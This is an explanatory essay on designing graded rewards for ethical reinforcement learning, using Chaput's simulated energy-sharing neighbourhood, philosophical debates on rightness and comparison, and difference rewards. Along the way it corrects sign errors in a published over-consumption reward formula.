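# Graded rewards for learning ethical behaviour when the best action is unknown

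## Why right-or-wrong rewards fall short when nobody knows the best action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring in more reward. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how autonomous systems could behave ethically, have taken up this method in recent years. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that change the reward to get ethical behaviour, far more than change any other part of the learning process. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the thinking behind this trend as the view that moral good and evil are just further goals for a user to specify, so a designer can write them into a reward and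 train the system with standard techniques.

The designer still has to choose the reward. The simplest choice is a binary reward, which is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. In ethical matters, though, the designer often cannot name the best action but can tell that one action is better than another. A graded reward uses that knowledge because it has many possible values and rises as actions get ethically better. The computer scientist Rémy Chaput (2022) developed this idea in a doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*.

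### How a system learns from rewards

At each step the system is in some situation (the literature says "state"), picks an action, and receives a reward and a new situation. The rule by which it picks is its policy. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the same objective, expected future discounted reward.

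A single reward covers only one step, so a system that chased the highest immediate reward could walk into a dead end. Suppose one action earns 1.0 now but leads to a situation where nothing earns more than 0.2 a step, while another earns 0.7 now and 0.7 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first is worth $1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8$ in the long run and the second is worth 7. These long-run figures are action values, or Q-values: the return the system can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. In Q-learning, a standard method that Chaput explains in the chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$, and after every step moves it a little towards what just happened:

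$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move.

A learning system improves its estimates only for the actions it tries. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has a similar problem. Staying with the first decent machine means never finding out whether another pays better, but a gambler who keeps switching never collects much. Learning systems therefore explore some of the time, usually by choosing an action at random or by adding random noise to an action.

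### A neighbourhood that shares its electricity

The chapter *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* describes Chaput's test case, a simulated energy grid. The small version has 20 households, five offices and one school, and a separate learning program runs each building. The buildings share a local power source such as a hydroelectric plant. Each also has solar panels, a battery and access to the national grid. Their hourly energy needs come from public data on buildings in Anchorage.

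At each step a program receives 11 observations, each a number between 0 and 1. Five cover the hour, the energy available locally, and the building's own battery, comfort and trading balance. The other six describe the neighbourhood: how equal comfort is across buildings, how much energy was wasted, how much the buildings over-consumed, the share of exchanges that avoided the national grid, the median comfort, and the proportion of buildings whose comfort is below half that median.

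The program then sets six numbers at once, again between 0 and 1, for how much energy to consume from the local grid, store from it, consume from the battery, give back to the neighbours, buy from the national grid and sell to it. Each number is a fraction of the building's maximum, which is 2,500 watt-hours for a household, 14,100 for an office and 205,000 for the school. If a household's first number is 0.48, it consumes 1,200 watt-hours from the local grid.

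Actions are judged by four moral values. Security of supply favours actions that improve a building's own comfort, and affordability counts against paying too much. Inclusiveness favours actions that make comfort more equal across buildings, and environmental sustainability favours staying off the national grid. Chaput preferred this setting to trolley-style dilemmas, which were never meant as realistic training cases. In the energy grid, some hours are easy and others require a compromise, as in ordinary life. The setting is also one of only two examples that Vishwanath and colleagues class as moderately sophisticated simulations, in a literature where toy grid worlds are common.

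### When the best action is known

Sometimes the designer does know what the best action is, and then a graded reward comes almost free. Weisenthal, Eckard and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology*, studied mice that press a lever for food. Each pellet starts a 60-second interval during which presses earn nothing, so the experimenter knows roughly what a mouse should do: wait out the minute, then press. Write $A^*$ for that optimal action, and the reward for any action $A$ is the squared distance from it with a minus sign:

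$$R(A) = -\lVert A - A^* \rVert^2$$

A perfect mouse scores 0, a mouse one unit off scores −1, and a mouse two units off scores −4. (Nobody trains the mice with this number. Weisenthal and colleagues use it to estimate how much more divergence from the optimum mice tolerate after exposure to a toxicant.)

The formula cannot be used without $A^*$. A designer who had $A^*$ for every situation would have little need for trial and error, because they could use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. As Chaput says in the chapter on rewards, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the reason for learning the behaviour is that nobody knows beforehand which action the system should take.

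The energy grid data give each building's need for every hour. For security of supply alone, the closer consumption comes to that need the better, so the target is known and a distance formula would work. But a household that meets its full need during a shortage may leave a neighbour short, and no dataset lists how much it should consume in that hour.

### Why nobody can fill in the list

The best action is hard to identify partly because there are so many possible actions. With just ten levels for each of the six action components, a household has a million possible actions at every step, and the 26 buildings together have $10^{156}$. Actions also affect later steps, since a household that empties its battery tonight cannot draw on it tomorrow. Chaput asks whether an almost perfect action that leaves few good options afterwards is better or worse than a merely good one that keeps them open.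 Answering would mean weighing the consequences of every action in every situation, which is computationally intractable over an unlimited horizon.

Missing facts are a separate problem that a faster computer would not solve. A building's program has no information about its neighbours' batteries or individual comfort, which Chaput keeps private, or about what the neighbours are about to do. The problem is much worse outside a simulation. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves begins by observing that most consequences of any action are unpredictable when it is chosen. Greaves thinks the "simple" form of this ignorance is harmless, roughly because unforeseeable effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, but finds the "complex" form worrying. As Friederich summarises the position, the complex form affects attempts to do good as effectively as possible, because people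 are typically clueless about the long-term effects of such attempts.

Sometimes the best action is unknown even when all the facts are known, because moral values conflict. In the talk recorded in the Carnegie Council's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen imagines three children who each claim a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Sen finds that no claim is easy to dismiss, and that the decision may stay partly arbitrary even after a full debate. The energy grid involves a similar conflict. According to the chapter *Learning behaviours*, energy is scarce most of the time by design, so buildings that all maximise their own comfort will most likely over-consume together.

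It is useful to distinguish these cases because better computers help with long-run consequences and better data help with missing facts, but neither helps with the flute case.

### Better without best

Chaput's thesis addresses this problem by explicitly assuming that a judge can rate the action a system took even when nobody knows which action it should have taken. The judge is whatever assigns the score, whether a formula, a set of rules, a person or a language model. Chaput adds that an action is rarely 100% correct or incorrect, so the reward should reflect improvements and deteriorations in behaviour.

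Political philosophy has a well-developed defence of the same assumption. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an otherwise identical United States where everybody had it. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that sorts societies only into "just" and "unjust" would class both as unjust, despite the improvement. A binary reward would likewise give both the same score. People also don't need to identify the perfect picture to judge a Picasso against a Dali. In the later book of the same name, which La Vie des idées quotes, Sen denies that there is any "analytical connection" between comparing two options and knowing the best one.

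Sen also argues that knowing Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare two lesser peaks. That seems right about comparing peaks, but a learning system is more like a climber, and a climber who only ever steps upwards can end up on a low hill, with a higher one across a valley. Reinforcement learning partly protects against this because action values include the later effects of an action, and exploration sometimes makes a large change. Chaput draws the exploration noise from a bell-shaped distribution for this reason, so that most changes are small and a few are large enough to get off the low hill.

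The assumption sometimes fails. Some pairs are too close to rank. Sen doubts that justice alone can settle whether a 40% top tax rate is more just than a 41% one, though he has no such doubts about slavery or torture. Conflicting values are a bigger problem. If an action is better for the neighbours but worse for the environment, someone has to weigh the two effects before calling it better overall.

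Ignorance of consequences is probably the most serious case. Complex cluelessness makes it hard to rank even two options, so looking for a better action instead of the best one does not solve the problem. The energy grid is workable because its judges rate things the simulator measures at each step, such as consumption, comfort and purchases. The learning program takes long-run effects into account only as far as later rewards reflect them.

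### From 20% over to 12% over

Chaput gives the example of a rule that a household may use at most 10% more energy than average. (The average must cover only households, because the school's range is 82 times as large and would dominate it.) If a household starts at 20% above average and then happens to try 12%, it has improved, but a binary reward is 0 both times because both levels are over the limit.

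The graded alternative subtracts what the household consumed from what the rule allows:

$$R = 1.1 \times \text{average} - \text{consumed}$$

(Chaput prints the subtraction the other way round, which would reward over-consumption, but the intention is clear.) Take an average of 1,000 watt-hours, and divide the result by that average to keep the numbers small:

| Household uses | Above average | Binary reward | Graded reward |
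|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 Wh | 30% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1,200 Wh | 20% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1,120 Wh | 12% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 1,100 Wh | 10% | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 Wh | 0% | 1 | +0.10 |

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) presents two algorithms. One of them, Q-SOM, adds noise to its usual action and shifts towards the noisy version only if $r + \gamma \max Q(s',a')$ is higher than the old $Q(s,a)$. Suppose a household has settled at 1,200 watt-hours, its situation stays the same from hour to hour, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Under the binary reward, the old action value is 0 and the noisy action, at 1,120 watt-hours, yields $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, so the program discards it. Under the graded reward, the old action value is $-0.10 / (1 - 0.9) = -1.0$ and the noisy action yields $-0.02 + 0.9 \times (-1.0) = -0.92$. This is higher,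 so the program moves towards 1,120 and explores from there.

A household that worsens from 12% to 30% over also loses nothing under the binary reward. The problem is resolution, the smallest ethical difference between two actions that changes the reward (Chaput calls it the reward's "gradient"). The binary reward changes only at 10%, whereas the formula gives different rewards for 20% and 19.99999%.

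Binary rewards can still work. A lucky random change could take the household from 20% over to 9% over in one step, and the reward of 1 would then reinforce the new behaviour. But noise perturbs all six components of the action together, and a lucky change becomes less likely as more of them have to land on the right side of a threshold at once. Rule-based judges can also recover some resolution by combining several thresholds. How much the extra resolution helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

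The graded formula also has a flaw. The reward keeps rising as consumption falls below the allowance, so a household that consumes nothing and leaves its inhabitants cold gets the top score, +1.10. A designer therefore has to decide what the number should measure before producing it from measurements, rules, people or language models. The designer must then decide how to reward change and how to combine several moral values into one reward, and finally test whether a system that scores well also behaves well.

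## Deciding what the number measures

Suppose a household's program receives a reward of 0.7. The designer may have meant that the action was fairly good, that it had a 70% chance of being the right one, or that it came 70% of the way to the ideal. In every case, the program adds the number to later rewards and shifts towards whatever brings a higher total. But the three meanings can favour different actions, so the designer has to choose one before working out how to compute the reward.

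### Goodness comes in degrees

Knoks and Slavkovik approach the question through metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies the basic concepts of morality and of other domains with standards, such as self-interest. They separate "right", "wrong" and "forbidden" from "good", "bad" and "better". On the standard view, goodness comes in degrees and an action can be neutral, whereas every action is either right or wrong, with no degrees of rightness. Like goodness, reasons come in degrees, since one reason can favour an action more strongly than another does.

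A reward comes in degrees too. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it can represent how good an action is, or how strong a reason there is to do it, but not whether the action is right. An action is right if it belongs to the policy that collects the most reward overall. For example, a household that leaves its battery full and its rooms cool this evening may earn a low reward now but still be doing the right thing, if the stored energy matters more tomorrow.

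A designer can still use a binary reward, with 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, but the learner adds up rewards over time, so it treats rightness as a quantity whatever the designer intended. With a discount factor of 0.9, right actions on the next two steps are worth 1.71 in total, compared with 1 for a right action now. The learner will therefore act wrongly now if acting rightly would rule out both later right actions.

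The choice of meaning matters because the program has no other moral standard to fall back on. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem called Cake or Death, in which a program does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is. The best policy is to ask a companion which it is and then act on the answer, and the problem's inventors call this policy sensible. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, the reward implies that killing three people is the morally best action in one of the two cases. (Taken literally, it is also three times as good as a cake.)

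Their main objection to reading the reward as goodness is that a single number allows only one respect in which an action can be good. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, while going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy. Reading the reward as a reason has the same problem, because most actions have several reasons for and against them, and a promise and a harm may be too different in kind to add. In the energy grid, a household that gives its stored energy to a cold neighbour scores well on inclusiveness and badly on its own security of supply. An overall score of 0.5 could describe that action or one that was mediocre on both.

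Knoks and Slavkovik think that separate rewards for separate values partly solve this. They are less satisfied with systems that always rank the values in the same order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

The moral score must also stay separate from success at the task. In a Pac-Man experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, a program inferred rewards from demonstrations of playing without eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred rewards blend ordinary game points with penalties for eating ghosts. Such a blend measures neither morality nor skill, so it gives no basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

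### Disputes about right and wrong

Some philosophers reject the standard view of rightness that this analysis takes for granted. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, would drop right and wrong from basic moral theory. Utilitarianism judges actions by how much well-being they produce, and Norcross thinks it should say only which actions are better than which, and by how much. Suppose people have a duty to give 10% of their income to charity. Someone who goes from 9% to 10% moves from acting wrongly to acting rightly, while someone who goes from 11% to 12% was already acting rightly. But if each step gives the poor an extra $5,000, a utilitarian has equal reason to encourage both.

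The same argument applies to the 10% energy allowance, because a household that cuts its use from 20% to 18% above average saves as much energy as one that cuts from 12% to 10%.

Norcross also argues that any threshold for rightness is arbitrary. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, denies that Norcross can show this, and sees no problem with deriving an absolute such as "right" from something that comes in degrees. *Is Norcross Right about Right* likewise argues that Norcross's case against the traditional accounts of rightness is unpersuasive. Lawlor seems right about at least some thresholds. A rule that a house must stay above freezing is not arbitrary, because the pipes burst below that temperature. The 10% allowance is much harder to defend this way.

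Other philosophers keep the concepts of right and wrong but hold that they come in degrees. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, holds that both vary on a continuous scale. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, illustrates the idea with three acts whose consequences have values of 100, 99 and 0. It seems reasonable to call the act worth 0 more wrong than the act worth 99, although neither is the best available. On another view, an act can be partly right and partly wrong, for instance because it raises total well-being but spreads it unequally. If any of these views is correct, a reward could measure rightness after all.

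In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka (2019) takes a position in between, holding that an act is either wrong or not, but that some wrong acts are more seriously wrong than others. On this view, murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than breaking a lunch date. Hurka compares this with height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one.

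How to measure seriousness is less clear. Suppose you should save ten people from drowning but save only six because you don't want to miss the start of a television show. Hurka thinks the score should give credit for the six, so that the seriousness of the wrong depends on the gap between what you did and what you should have done. A designer who doesn't know the best action can't compute that gap, but can still tell that saving six is better than saving three, whether the maximum was ten or twenty.

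Hurka also discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that counts against reading 0.7 as a 70% chance of being right. A doctor can choose among three treatments. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The third is safe and would cure the patient almost entirely. The doctor should clearly choose the third, even though it is certainly not the best treatment given all the facts. If the reward is the probability of being right, the safe treatment scores 0 and each of the others scores 0.5, so a learner would choose one of those and risk killing the patient. A reward for how good the outcome is avoids this if it scores the near-cure close enough to the full cure.

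### Comparing without an ideal

The remaining reading is that the number measures closeness to the ideal. This has some appeal because it worked for the mice at the lever. But Sen argues that distance from an ideal does not rank societies, because they fall short of perfect justice in different ways. Some violate liberties and others distribute goods unfairly, and knowing the ideal does not tell anyone how to weigh these failures against each other.

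The same problem arises for a household even if the designer knows its ideal action. One household might give its neighbours 200 watt-hours less than it should, and another might buy 200 watt-hours too much from the national grid. The distance formula gives both the same score, although the first error leaves people in cold homes and the second slightly raises demand on the grid. So the designer needs a way to compare actions even when the ideal is known, and having one often makes the ideal unnecessary.

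Sen's wider claim is that an ideal is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) calls this the Redundancy Claim, and accepts it for blatant injustices but not in general. La Vie des idées raises a related objection to Sen's comparison with mountains. People can compare two peaks because they agree that the measure is height, but they disagree about the measure of justice, which might be liberty or collective happiness.

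A defender of Sen can reply that a measure differs from an ideal. A designer who scores how equal comfort is across the buildings can rank two actions without knowing the most equal distribution the neighbourhood could reach. People with different measures also often agree in blatant cases. I think this reply refutes the claim that comparisons need an ideal, but the objection still matters to a designer, who has to choose a measure and is making a moral choice.

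Sen also warns that a series of comparisons is certain to lead to a best option only if the ranking covers every pair and is consistent, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. This applies to any system that improves step by step.

### Order, distance and zero

Even when everyone agrees on a ranking, the designer still has to turn it into numbers, and numbers can carry more or less information:

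| Scale | What the numbers fix | Changes that lose nothing | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and relative distances | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, distances and a true zero | Multiplying by a positive number | Weight |

A learner that adds or averages rewards needs at least an interval scale, because its choices depend on the distances between scores, and an ordinal scale gives only their order. If a full cure for Jackson's patient scores 1 and death scores 0, the gamble averages 0.5. The learner picks the safe treatment if its near-cure scores 0.9, but gambles if the near-cure scores 0.4, even though both sets of scores put the three outcomes in the same order.

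Hurka thinks moral intuition can supply rough distances and even ratios, since the duty not to murder seems more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. Other researchers prefer to avoid distances. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents learning methods that use only the order of rewards, on the grounds that a wrong order is easier to fix than wrong numbers. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the example of a platform game in which jumping usually brings progress but occasionally kills the character. An algorithm that averages numerical rewards may stand still, because the few deaths lower the average for jumping. The ordinal algorithm jumps if jumping is better more often than worse.

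That may work in a platform game, but it is a bad way to treat patients. The gamble turns out better than the safe treatment half the time and worse the other half, so a method that only counts wins and losses rates the two equally. If the gamble's chance of death fell to 40%, the method would rank it higher. When harms are rare but severe, much of the moral information lies in how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

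Some tasks also require a true zero. Suppose a system can continue for 10 steps, earning 0.4 at each, or stop at once and earn 0. Without discounting, continuing returns 4, so it beats stopping. Now subtract 0.5 from the reward for every step. Each step earns −0.1, continuing returns −1, and stopping wins. The ranking of the steps and the distances between them are exactly as before. In general, if a designer multiplies every reward by $a$ and adds $b$, the return over $T$ steps becomes

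$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a\,r_t+b)=a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t+bT$$

The term $bT$ makes no difference if every policy runs for the same number of steps. If the system can affect $T$, a positive $b$ favours continuing and a negative $b$ favours stopping.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested programs that learn from demonstrations and receive rewards from a second program. When all rewards were positive, the learners ran to the time limit in every environment and failed the task. All-negative rewards worked better where an episode could end early only if the learner completed the task. In an environment with several possible endings, all-negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes, because the learners chose the quickest ending.

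*DERAIL* (2020) tests for this problem with two versions of a tiny environment, one where every step earns +1 and one where every step earns −1. A learner biased towards stopping early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one. A designer who infers scores from pairwise choices can easily end up with an arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to the learned values does not change how well they fit the choices, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains.

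In an ethical setting, stopping might mean handing a case over to a human. Zero should then be the value of handing over, so that a positive score means the system does more good by carrying on. Norcross suggests a different zero for states of the world, where a being counts as positive if its conscious experience is better than no experience. That is a real distinction, but it doesn't determine whether a machine should continue its task.

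For an energy grid that runs indefinitely, where the reward's zero is set does not affect the learned behaviour. The reward under the 10% rule was $1.1 \times \text{average} - \text{consumed}$. Replacing 1.1 with 1.5 adds the same amount to every action's reward, as long as the household's own effect on the average is negligible, so the learned behaviour is the same whether the rule allows 10% extra or 50%. The formula rewards using less energy but does not enforce the limit, so a designer who cares about the limit has to add it separately.

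### Actions that nobody can rank

All three scales assume that someone can rank the actions. Sen thinks some pairs, like the rival claims to the flute, may stay unranked even with full information. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose a household can either send 300 watt-hours to a cold neighbour or avoid buying 500 from the national grid, and careful judges cannot say which is better. If the designer gives the gift 0.6 and the avoided purchase 0.5, the reward contains a ranking that the judges never made. Equal scores also fail. If the gift rises to 301 watt-hours, it becomes slightly better, so its score must now be higher than that of the avoided purchase. The program will then choose the gift every time, though the judges will probably be as undecided as before.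 Two numbers are always either ranked or equal, so a single score cannot represent two options that are neither.

This matters more for a machine than for a person who faces such a choice once. A program that faces the conflict every hour will resolve it the same way each time, because of one extra watt-hour. The designer can keep separate scores for the two values and leave the difficult comparisons to a person. Sen points out that an incomplete ranking still settles many cases. If an action is better for the neighbours and no worse in any other respect, there is no need to weigh the two values against each other.

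### One scale, or a scale with prohibitions

Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person or telling a lie, are wrong because of the kind of act they are. Norcross admits that the argument about charity does not work against them, since whether an act is a killing is not normally a matter of degree. A designer who shares their view has to decide whether a very low score is enough to represent "forbidden".

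When a learner adds scores, enough good can outweigh a serious wrong. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning has the same logic as act utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most good, and so inherits its problems. Suppose a doctor can kill one person and use the organs to save five patients. If each life saved scores 1 and the killing scores −3, the total is +2 and the learner kills. Increasing the penalty to 6 prevents this for five patients but not for seven. Hurka's intuition is that saving the five does little or nothing to make the killing less seriously wrong, and no finite penalty can reflect that for every number of patients.

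Discounting helps only partly. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so a penalty of 20 outweighs anything the system could gain from an action that is sure to cause a violation. But a 1% risk of the violation lowers the expected reward by only 0.2, and the system will take that risk for any gain above 0.2.

Roff suggests that constraints on what a system may do could be a simpler remedy. A designer can impose them alongside the graded reward, for instance by removing forbidden actions from the list of options. But prohibitions can conflict. Hurka gives the example of Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must either kill his daughter or fail the Greek expedition he leads. If both are forbidden, the system has no permitted option and needs some measure of how serious each violation is to choose between them.

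A single scale is better when the designer would trade one good for another at some rate, such as a little less comfort for a lot less waste. Prohibitions suit the few acts that no ordinary benefit could justify. They also need a numerical limit on risk, because almost every action carries some tiny risk of serious harm and would be ruled out by a ban on all risk. In the energy grid, the designer could grade comfort, cost and waste, and exclude any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of cutting off power to a home where someone depends on a ventilator.

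## Scoring actions by their measured effects

The most direct way to produce a graded reward is to measure an action's effects and use a formula to compute a score from them. The energy grid suits this approach because the simulator already measures comfort, inequality and over-consumption. The simulator's current documentation, *The SmartGrid use-case*, matches these measures to moral values. Comfort stands for security of supply, equality of comfort for inclusiveness, and over-consumption "partially" for environmental sustainability.

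A building's comfort can serve directly as its reward, but inequality and over-consumption are properties of the whole neighbourhood. Because all 26 buildings act at once, the measurement at the end of the hour doesn't show which of them made things better or worse.

### Separating one building's effect from everyone else's

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A designer could score each agent (here, each building's program) only on the part of the system it can observe, but agents trained this way often work against each other. If the designer instead gave every agent the same score for the whole group, the agents would share a goal, but each would have trouble detecting its own effect on the score.

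Suppose the group's score is the sum of 26 contributions, and a household is comparing two actions, one of which is 0.1 better for the neighbourhood. The other 25 contributions vary independently from hour to hour, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$, five times the difference the household needs to detect. The household would have to try each action about 200 times before the expected gap between the two average scores was twice its standard error.

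The difference reward deals with this by subtracting what the group would have scored without the agent:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is the situation together with everyone's actions, $G$ is the group's score, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$'s contribution. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use a more general version, in which the designer replaces the agent's action with some fixed action, such as doing nothing. (They call it the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees how his town would have fared without him.)

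To see why this works, hold the other agents' actions fixed and compare two actions, $a$ and $b$, that agent $i$ could take. The subtracted term is a baseline that doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it cancels:

$$D_i(a) - D_i(b) = G(a) - G(b)$$

Any action that raises the agent's reward therefore raises the group's score by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert call a reward "factored" when it always moves in the same direction as the group's score. The agent's reward is factored whichever fixed action the designer chooses.

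The subtraction also removes noise. In the example above, the other 25 contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so one try is enough to measure the effect of the household's own action. When contributions interact, some noise remains, but usually much less than in the shared score.

Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one imperfect measuring device in a set so that the devices' errors would cancel out. In results averaged over 1,000 runs, agents that received the shared score had difficulty learning. The best results came from a variant whose baseline is the group's expected score over all the actions the agent might have taken.

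In *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Yliniemi and Tumer had 100 agents of two types choose among seven bars. Each bar was best with about five customers and an even mix of types. Agents rewarded only for their own bar undermined each other by all going to the quiet ones, and more training didn't help. Agents trained on the shared score improved slowly, while those trained on difference rewards summed over both aims came close to their final performance after 1,500 of the 15,000 rounds. When Yliniemi and Tumer then made 20 of the agents selfish, performance collapsed in the groups trained on the shared score, while the group trained on summed difference rewards lost 98.4% less on a measure that combines both aims.

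In these experiments the designer could calculate exactly what the group would have scored otherwise. In a real neighbourhood, the designer would have to model what the other households would have done, and the accuracy of the reward would depend on the accuracy of that model.

### Rewarding equality of comfort

The equity reward of Chaput and colleagues applies this idea to the Hoover index, a measure of inequality. The index is the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal:

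$$H = \frac{\sum_i |x_i - \bar{x}|}{2\sum_i x_i}$$

Take three households, A, B and C, with comforts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the distances from it add up to 0.6, so the index is $0.6 / (2 \times 1.8) = 0.167$. The group's score is one minus the index, or 0.833. Each household's reward is this score minus the score for the other two:

$$R_i = (1 - H_{\text{all}}) - (1 - H_{\text{others}}) = H_{\text{others}} - H_{\text{all}}$$

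| Household | Comfort | Comforts of the others | Index for the others | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.167 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.250 | +0.083 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.100 | −0.067 |

If A lowers its comfort to 0.7, the index for all three falls to 0.146 and A's reward rises to about +0.021. The reward keeps rising until A's comfort falls to 0.45, the mean of the other two, where it reaches +0.056. The reward therefore responds to small changes in comfort, and nobody had to specify how much comfort A should have.

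But A earns the extra 0.021 even if no one gains from its sacrifice, as when it turns down the heating and the saved energy goes to waste. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A designer who mainly cares about the cold household could instead measure the comfort of the worst-off, which A cannot raise just by making itself colder.

Household C, the worst off, is the only one with a negative reward. This doesn't harm its learning, because the grid runs indefinitely and adding a constant to every reward would not change what C learns. If C's comfort rises to 0.5, its reward rises to −0.017, so it still learns to seek more comfort. The minus sign is misleading only if someone reads it as a judgement of C's conduct, since C may be cold because A took most of the energy. The equity reward also ignores past consumption, although *Learning behaviours*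 acknowledges that a household that consumed less than average earlier might be entitled to more now.

The baseline has a more serious problem. Chaput and colleagues describe it as the equity there would have been if the agent had not acted, but the formula, like the released code in *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.equity*, removes the household from the list and leaves the others' comforts unchanged. If the household had done nothing, it would still exist, with colder rooms, and its neighbours could have used the energy it left.

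This can break the guarantee that a higher reward means a better group score. Suppose each household needs 1,000 watt-hours, comfort is the share of that need it meets, and the three households are using all of a fixed supply of 1,800 watt-hours. If A takes 100 watt-hours from C, the comforts of A, B and C change from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the group's score falls from 0.833 to 0.778. But A's reward rises from 0 to 0.028, because taking energy from C also makes B and C more unequal, and the formula compares the group's score with the score of those two alone.

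If the baseline simulated A doing nothing, A's comfort would be 0 and its neighbours could use its share, giving them comforts of, say, 1.0 and 0.8. That baseline would stay the same whatever A did, so taking C's energy would lower A's reward from +0.167 to +0.111, the same drop as in the group's score.

Deletion works when an agent's absence leaves everything else unchanged. Yliniemi and Tumer use it for the bars, where someone who stays at home only makes one bar less full. For a second task, in which 50 robots push a load towards a goal, they calculate where the load would have been if a given robot had applied no force. Deletion may also work within a single hour of the energy simulator, because the simulated national grid automatically covers any shortage. On a grid with a fixed supply, the designer should simulate inaction instead.

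### An over-consumption formula that rewards consumption

Over-consumption is the energy that buildings take beyond the local supply. Write $OC$ for this amount and $T$ for all the energy that buildings consume or store from the local grid. The group's score is $1 - OC/T$. Following the same recipe as for equity, the reward should be

$$R_i = \left(1 - \frac{OC}{T}\right) - \left(1 - \frac{OC_{-i}}{T_{-i}}\right)$$

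where the subscript $-i$ marks the amounts without building $i$. Chaput and colleagues print something different:

$$R_i = 1 - \frac{OC}{T} - \frac{OC - \text{taken}_i}{T_{-i}}$$

The thesis chapter has the same formula, and the released code, *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.over_consumption*, differs only by dividing both fractions by $T$. Each version omits the second "1 −", which reverses the sign of the baseline. In addition, $OC - \text{taken}_i$ can be negative, although over-consumption cannot be.

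Suppose the local supply is 1,200 watt-hours and the other buildings take 900:

| Building takes | Over-consumption | Corrected reward | Printed formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Wh | 0 Wh | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 Wh | 0 Wh | 0 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 600 Wh | 300 Wh | −0.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The corrected reward is the same for the first two actions and penalises the third. The printed formula rewards the building for using up whatever energy the others left, and gives a higher reward for overshooting by 300 watt-hours than for taking nothing. The code gives those two actions the same reward.

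The wrong sign does harm only in combination with the negative values, which turn the affected term into a bonus for taking energy. Without them, the building could not influence that term. When the other buildings have already exhausted the supply, $OC - \text{taken}_i$ is their own over-consumption, and the printed formula differs from the corrected one by a constant. Energy in the simulation is scarce most of the time, so the error may have had little effect on what the programs learned. Anyone reusing the formula should still restore the missing "1 −" and set negative over-consumption to zero.

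### Q-SOM and Q-DSOM

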